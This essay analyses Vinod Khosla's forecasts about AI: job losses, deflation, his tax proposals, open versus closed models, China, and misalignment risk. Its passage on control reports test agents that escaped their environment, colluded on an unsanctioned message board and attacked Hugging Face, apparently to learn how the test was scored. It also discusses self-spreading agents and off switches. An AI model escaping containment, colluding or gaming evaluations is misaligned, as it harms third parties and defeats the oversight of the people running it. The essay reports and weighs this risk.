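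Khosla replies that monetary policy will lose much of its force. Central banks have refined it for small changes, he writes, and people respond differently to a typhoon than to a wind. His argument has some merit, since interest rates can't go far below zero and Japan's central bank struggled for years against a much milder deflation. But a central bank can also finance direct payments to households, and the universal basic income Khosla favors would be a convenient way to deliver them, so it could help prevent the deflation he predicts.

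Khosla expects an extraordinary fall in prices. He told Fortune that by 2040 an income of $30,000, and maybe one of $10,000, would buy much more than $100,000 does today. For that to happen, prices would have to fall by at least 8 percent a year for 14 years, or at least 15 percent a year for the $10,000 figure. By comparison, American consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

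Khosla argues that this deflation would be benign because goods would be abundant, but it would still make debts harder to repay. If prices and incomes fell by 90 percent, someone who still owed $300,000 on a house would have as much trouble repaying it as someone who owes $3 million today. Governments would have the same trouble with their debts. Khosla concedes that housing, which accounts for most household debt, is the hardest thing to make cheap.

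A darker version of Khosla's forecast frightened investors in February 2026. It was a scenario from Citrini Research, a financial newsletter, which Lichtenberg (2026) sets beside Khosla's views in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*. Citrini imagined American unemployment of 10.2 percent in 2028 and a 38 percent fall in share prices, as machines replaced workers but not their spending. In a reply to Citrini rather than Khosla, the trading firm Citadel Securities said that demand for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year and that past leaps in productivity had raised real incomes.

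Khosla and Citrini differ mainly over whether people who lose their wages will still have money to spend. Khosla says they will if governments adopt something like a basic income. But the money would have to arrive early, and he expects the political drive for structural change to start only in the early 2030s, after AI can do most jobs.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve, finds that the boom in AI data centers has so far raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Investment booms normally raise such prices, so the increase is weak evidence of what will happen to prices once the data centers are running.

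### Where the lost wages would go

The wages that employers save by using AI stay in the economy. If a firm replaces a worker who costs $100,000 with AI that costs $10,000, the other $90,000 goes to the owners as profit, to customers as lower prices, or partly to each. Customers get more of it when competition is strong, but if a few companies control the best models, the chips or the electricity, those companies get more. The $15 trillion that Khosla expects to "go away" would therefore mostly change hands, and he agrees that much of it would go to the owners of capital.

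Even a deliberately extreme scenario from economists is much milder than Khosla's. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's own institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) imagine AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. But by then the economy is growing 15 percent a year. Total pay would shrink only if output grew by less than a third while labor's share was falling, and at 15 percent a year output grows that much in little more than two years. The average worker could therefore be better off while millions of people lost their incomes, which is the combination Khosla says governments must deal with.

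Khosla's answer in 2024 was a universal basic income. In March 2026 he became more specific and proposed that from 2030 nobody earning under $100,000 a year should pay federal income tax. The government would make up the shortfall by taxing capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets, at the same rates as wages. He called this "tax neutral".

Fortune (2026) estimated that households with incomes under $100,000 pay at most $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in income tax. On that estimate, the plan would lose far more than the roughly $400 billion in extra revenue that Khosla later expected from capital gains. But the estimate is almost certainly far too high. Internal Revenue Service figures for 2022 suggest that filers with incomes below roughly $100,000 paid about an eighth of all income tax, or less than $300 billion.

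The $400 billion figure is less certain. A higher rate gives investors a reason to delay selling, and under current American law the gain on an asset held until death largely escapes income tax. Bunn and Muresianu note that soaring AI shares can produce taxable gains when investors sell them. The government collects nothing from those gains until then.

A more basic weakness of the March plan is that an income tax exemption doesn't help people who have no income. Khosla fixed this in June by directing the capital gains money first to people whose jobs AI had affected. The remainder would pay for tax relief, with the threshold lowered to $75,000. He also proposed a 20 percent tax on AI computing and robot labor after 2030, and a national fund that would own shares in AI companies. Bunn and Muresianu had objected the same month that taxes on computing would penalize the adoption of new technology.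 Khosla says he also dislikes such taxes, but thinks they are necessary if AI shrinks the payroll that the government now taxes.

Khosla thinks his measures could raise close to a trillion dollars a year by the late 2030s, which is only about a fifteenth of the $15 trillion in pay that he expects to mostly disappear. That comes to roughly $3,000 a year for each American, a decent income only if prices fell by 90 percent. If central banks prevented that fall, much more of the lost pay would become profits in current dollars, and the government would have to tax those profits much more heavily than he suggests.

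### The labor market in 2026

Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, describe AI's effects on American employment as small and somewhat mixed. They also find little effect on productivity so far and attribute its recent pickup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were also finding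 fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the decline there.

None of this looks like two thirds of all work disappearing, but it fits fairly well with the early stage Khosla described in 2024, when he wrote that life might not feel dramatically different for five years. An employer whose staff each supervise four AI "interns" also needs fewer human interns.

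Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had about 35 staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says he believes ten people with today's AI could do most of what the council did then. That is a cut of about 70 percent, close to Khosla's figure for the whole economy, though an office that produces memos and reports is unusually easy to automate. Furman does not think the council should necessarily shrink, since its staff could do new things instead. He worries about the people who used to learn the profession by doing the work that AI can now do.

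Several AI executives now make less alarming predictions about jobs. According to *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In June he said he had meant that it would help people complete them. Sam Altman admitted in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off".

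Altman's admission carries some weight, because he was conceding a mistake about something anyone can check. Suleyman's clarification carries less, because a company that sells AI to office workers has a reason to tell them that AI won't replace them. Khosla kept to his prediction. In his June article he wrote that he was "certain" AI would do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs, and he used the word "will" this time.

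## Objections to his views on open models and misaligned AI

Someone who expects AI to put millions of people out of work might want it to arrive slowly, but Khosla replies that China won't wait. He was already making this argument in May 2023, when he warned that an American pause in AI research would benefit China (Prakash, 2023, *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks*). He uses it against both people who want companies to publish their best models for anyone to download and people who want companies to build those models more slowly.

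In his 2024 essay for Khosla Ventures, Khosla predicts that the leading country in AI will supply the world with free doctors and tutors as well as weapons. He expects this to bring it economic power, then political influence in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, and eventually a large say in which political system prevails. He imagines Chinese bots holding private conversations with Western voters. He also thinks China may become more dangerous if debt and an aging population weaken it.

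Leading in AI plausibly brings influence. But "losing" could mean anything from Chinese companies outselling American ones to China dominating much of the world, and Khosla rarely distinguishes between these outcomes. In March 2026 he told Fortune, about China's system, "I couldn't argue that that's a bad system, I just don't like it". Suppose he thinks losing to China is a hundred times as likely as human extinction. Losing would still have to be a hundredth as bad as extinction for the two dangers to be equal. That is about as bad as 80 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War.

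Even if losing to China is a greater danger than losing control of AI, a particular safety rule might still be worth adopting if it greatly reduced the risk of losing control and delayed American companies by only a few weeks.

### The Manhattan Project argument

In March 2024 Khosla posted in defense of OpenAI, in which his firm had invested, after Elon Musk sued it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, responded by accusing him of "lobbying to ban open source". According to Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, Khosla then asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, and added that AI was "more serious for national security".

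Andreessen took Khosla's comparison to the Manhattan Project literally to show where it leads. The project had security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards, whereas he called AI labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He assumed that China was already downloading their research every night, perhaps after bribing the cleaners. If Khosla was right, he argued, the government would have to nationalize OpenAI immediately. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) makes clear that Andreessen didn't want this. He called all of it absurd because "AI isn't nukes, it's math".

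The slogan is weak, because a bomb design is also just physics on paper. Most countries can't use one because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to get. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers to run it, and the developer can never recall the copy. In that respect, publishing weights gives away more than publishing a bomb design would. But a model, unlike a bomb, also has many harmless uses. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Khosla that AI models are "more like Linux or Wikipedia" than a doomsday device, according to The Free Press Journal's *'My Investment In OpenAI Has No Impact On My Opinions'*. LeCun also attributed Khosla's position to paranoia about China and his stake in OpenAI. Khosla admitted to the paranoia but denied that the stake had influenced him, pointing out that he had lobbied for a tax that venture capitalists oppose.

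Khosla rejects the nuclear comparison when safety researchers make it. In the essay he calls it "somewhat misplaced", arguing that AI is a tool that people can design and guide. He could reconcile this with his own use of the Manhattan Project by saying that he invokes its strategic importance, not the bomb's destructive power. In his posts he does write mostly about winning "economically and politically". But that is a weaker case for secrecy, because plenty of economically important software is open.

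Another objection is that secrecy concentrates power. *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, from the Spanish business school IESE, argues that licensing powerful models would favor large established companies and especially hurt anyone who wants to share models freely. LeCun thinks people need a variety of AI models for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. Khosla relies on variety too, dismissing the fear of a single despotic AI in the essay on the grounds that many AIs will serve different interests. If frontier models had to stay closed, several could still exist, but a few companies would decide what they were like and who could use them.

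Khosla replies that he objects only to opening the most advanced models. In a Bloomberg interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*, he called himself "still a big fan of open source" in almost all other areas, including less advanced AI. He also agreed with Andreessen that leading labs need better security and said the government should require it. He told Joaquin that open models might be compatible with national security if agencies vetted them before release. Today's frontier models will be ordinary in a year or two, so his ban would in practice delay their release, which is much easier to defend than banning it permanently.

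### Chinese open models and distillation

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model, Kimi K3, that topped coding leaderboards within a day. EconDash reports that, by most accounts, it rivals some leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Khosla blamed American immigration policy, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, presumably because it keeps out talented researchers.

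IESE mentions the argument that blocking open models is pointless once China has caught up. That argument is slightly overstated, because Kimi K3 rivals only some of the leading models. If an American company published the weights of the best one, the remaining gap would close immediately.

But keeping American models closed also has a drawback, because businesses around the world build on free models, and many of the good ones are Chinese. Airbnb's customer-service chatbot, for example, runs on Alibaba's Qwen (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*). In October 2025, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen's firm, called open-source AI "China's game right now" (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*). In *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future* (a16z, 2026), Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz argues that America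 kept its own models closed and let Chinese models encode the values that billions of devices will use.

Andreessen Horowitz also has investments to protect, since startups benefit from free models, but this is probably the best objection to Khosla's position because it starts from his own fear of Chinese influence in poorer countries. A clinic there is more likely to run a free Chinese model than to pay for an American one. But China may not remain a source of free models. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said he was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed the release of models this good, given the potential risks.

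In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights.

If the agencies are right, keeping the weights secret doesn't keep a model's abilities secret, so long as the company sells access to it. That is awkward for Khosla, but also for Andreessen, because a Chinese company that could get the weights from spies would have little reason to distill the model from its answers. And if Chinese developers value the answers this much, they would presumably value the weights even more, as Khosla says. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that one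 US official saw distillation as the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Closing American frontier models probably preserves some of the lead, perhaps a few months. It also leaves much of the market for free models to China.

### From "not worthy of a conversation" to a serious risk

Khosla has long ranked other dangers above misalignment. Fortune (2015) reported that he was more worried about gene editing. *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (Robison, 2023) reports his remarks at a conference in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board briefly ousted Sam Altman. He said that sentient AI was about as likely to kill everyone as an asteroid, called the subject "sort of not worthy of a conversation", and said the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher.

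Nine months later, in the essay, he called a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" probably the most significant threat that AI poses and said people must take it seriously. He also accepted that AI might rapidly escape human control. But he still compared the risk to an asteroid impact and ranked it far below the risk of falling behind China.

If Khosla means the asteroid comparison literally, he thinks the risk from misaligned AI is tiny. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in ten from misaligned AI. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk from craters and telescope surveys. Nobody has comparable data on AI, so Ord's one in ten is partly guesswork. Any figure as low as one in a million would be too, and asserting it would take much more confidence.

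The word "sentient" also makes the danger sound more exotic than it is. A chess program can beat a person without, as far as anyone knows, wanting or feeling anything. Safety researchers worry about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, whether or not they have feelings.

### His reasons for expecting control

Khosla writes that either AI is powerful enough "to understand and follow our direction or it isn't", and that critics can't have it both ways. He is answering people who fear that machines will misunderstand human values, and he has a point against them. But he treats understanding and following as one ability. An AI could understand what people want and still act against it, as a con artist does with a victim.

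In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. It is hard to believe that the agents mistakenly thought OpenAI wanted them to attack another company.

Khosla also argues that there will be many AIs, which are unlikely to turn against humanity all at once. If ten AIs each had a 10 percent chance of turning and their behavior was unrelated, the chance of all ten turning would be one in ten billion, but it would be 10 percent if whatever made one turn made them all turn. METR found that in the July incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. These agents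 all worked for one company, so the incident is weak evidence about rival companies' AIs. But rivals use similar data and training methods, and distillation makes their models more alike. People could also be in serious trouble if only some AIs turned against them.

Khosla also cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who wants AI to be uncertain about what people want so that it keeps asking for approval. Khosla says this makes it "improbable for AI to go rogue", though he adds that success isn't guaranteed. Russell and three colleagues worked out the idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an AI estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first gives the user a chance to switch it off, and the user knows which case it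 is, the user will switch it off in the bad case. The −10 then becomes 0 and the average rises to 6, which gives the AI a reason to leave the off switch alone.

This works only if the AI really is trying to give people what they want, is unsure what that is, and trusts the user's judgment. An AI that is certain gains nothing by waiting. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes the idea as a replacement for the usual way of building AI, but developers have not adopted it as the basis for their frontier models. They mostly train a model to predict text and then reward the behavior they like. Russell's claim that AI would be safer if developers built it differently is a reason to worry about the AI they are building now. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.

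Khosla also cites Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, for the view that alignment problems are solvable. Christiano does hold that view, but in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

The best recent evidence for Khosla is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If people are safe mainly because models have limited capabilities, then making models more capable as fast as possible increases the risk. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling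 at maximum speed for much longer".

Khosla's argument against treaties is that nobody can verify how a country uses AI, whereas the use of nuclear or biological weapons is obvious. However, arms treaties mostly restrict building and possessing weapons, and inspectors are more likely to detect the training of frontier models than their use, because training takes enormous data centers with specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Biological weapons are also an odd example, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then ran a huge secret program for years.

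That history does support his general pessimism, and cheaper training would too, since smaller data centers are easier to hide. On a panel in November 2026, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026). He was responding to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who wants a pause in frontier training. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. But the United States and the Soviet Union did sign those treaties, so the comparison doesn't support Khosla's stronger word, "pointless".

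### Six million children

When Khosla compares the risk from AI with six million preventable child deaths a year, he imagines AI killing six million people too. But the people he is answering fear it will kill everyone, about 1,300 times as many.

His argument becomes easier to judge with that corrected. Suppose that slowing AI by a year would cost six million lives, and that it would also lower the probability of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the delay breaks even when:

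reduction in extinction risk = 6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points

At Ord's estimate of one in ten, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed one part in 133 of the danger. At the asteroid estimate of one in a million, even removing all of the danger would justify a delay of only about twelve hours. The argument therefore depends almost completely on how large the risk is and how much of it a delay would remove.

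The six million figure is also out of date. The United Nations estimates that 4.8 million children under five died in 2023 from all causes, down from about ten million in 2000. If 63 percent of those deaths were preventable, as in the old *Lancet* estimate, the figure would be about three million. A defender of Khosla could reply that he is being too modest, because advanced AI might also save adults, and about 60 million people of all ages die each year.

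| Deaths caused by a year's delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 6 million (Khosla's figure) | 0.075 percentage points |
| 3 million (63 percent of child deaths in 2023) | 0.038 percentage points |
| 30 million (half of all deaths) | 0.375 percentage points |

Even on the assumptions in the last row, a year's delay would be justified if the risk were 10% and the delay removed 4% of that risk. Counting future generations would lower all three thresholds, since extinction would also prevent their lives.

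Slowing frontier development need not keep AI doctors from children, and assuming that it would is the larger mistake. Existing models do well at diagnosis, and clinics could keep adopting them while developers paused work on more powerful ones.

A delay could also do nothing to reduce the risk, for example if American developers wasted the year or a less careful Chinese developer took the lead. The possibility of a Chinese lead is Khosla's real argument against slowing down, and the point about six million deaths adds little to it.

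### Off switches, regulation and the calls to slow down

Khosla's own remedies are more safety research, compulsory off switches and regulation later, or as he puts it, "no regulation before its time".

An off switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time and the AI hasn't copied itself elsewhere. Ball has warned of "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A developer also can't switch off a model that strangers have downloaded. This is a better argument against open frontier models than the comparison to the Manhattan Project, and it doesn't depend on competition with China.

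California tried to require something close to what Khosla wants. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to keep the ability to shut those models down. According to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, so at least three of the researchers Khosla discusses in his essay thought it was time for regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats from AI might emerge quickly.

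A month later, Khosla called Wiener "clueless" about the national security dangers and said that a state legislator lacked the expertise to handle global risks. Wiener called the remarks arrogant and said he had worked with experts such as Hinton, according to Founders' Daily Briefing's *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author*. Khosla already agrees that somebody should require off switches. He may be right that AI is a matter for the federal government, but that argument only concerns who should impose the requirement.

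Since then, many people in the industry have moved away from his position. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary, Fortune (2026) reports. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman and Musk backed him, according to Wheatley (2026). Khosla praised Altman's values in March, but he doesn't appear to have responded publicly to these calls.

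The Trump administration has responded much as Khosla might. Axios quotes one official as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a serious objection to an American company or the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one to the July statement, whose signatories want an international framework for much the same reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that no single lab can realistically slow down by itself.

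In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if racing carries a substantial risk of killing everyone, each side would rather slow down, provided it could be sure the other would too. China's leaders would also die if AI escaped human control, so they have a reason to want an agreement to slow down if they believe the risk is real. Khosla's case against a treaty therefore depends partly on his belief that the risk is small and partly on the difficulty of detecting cheating.
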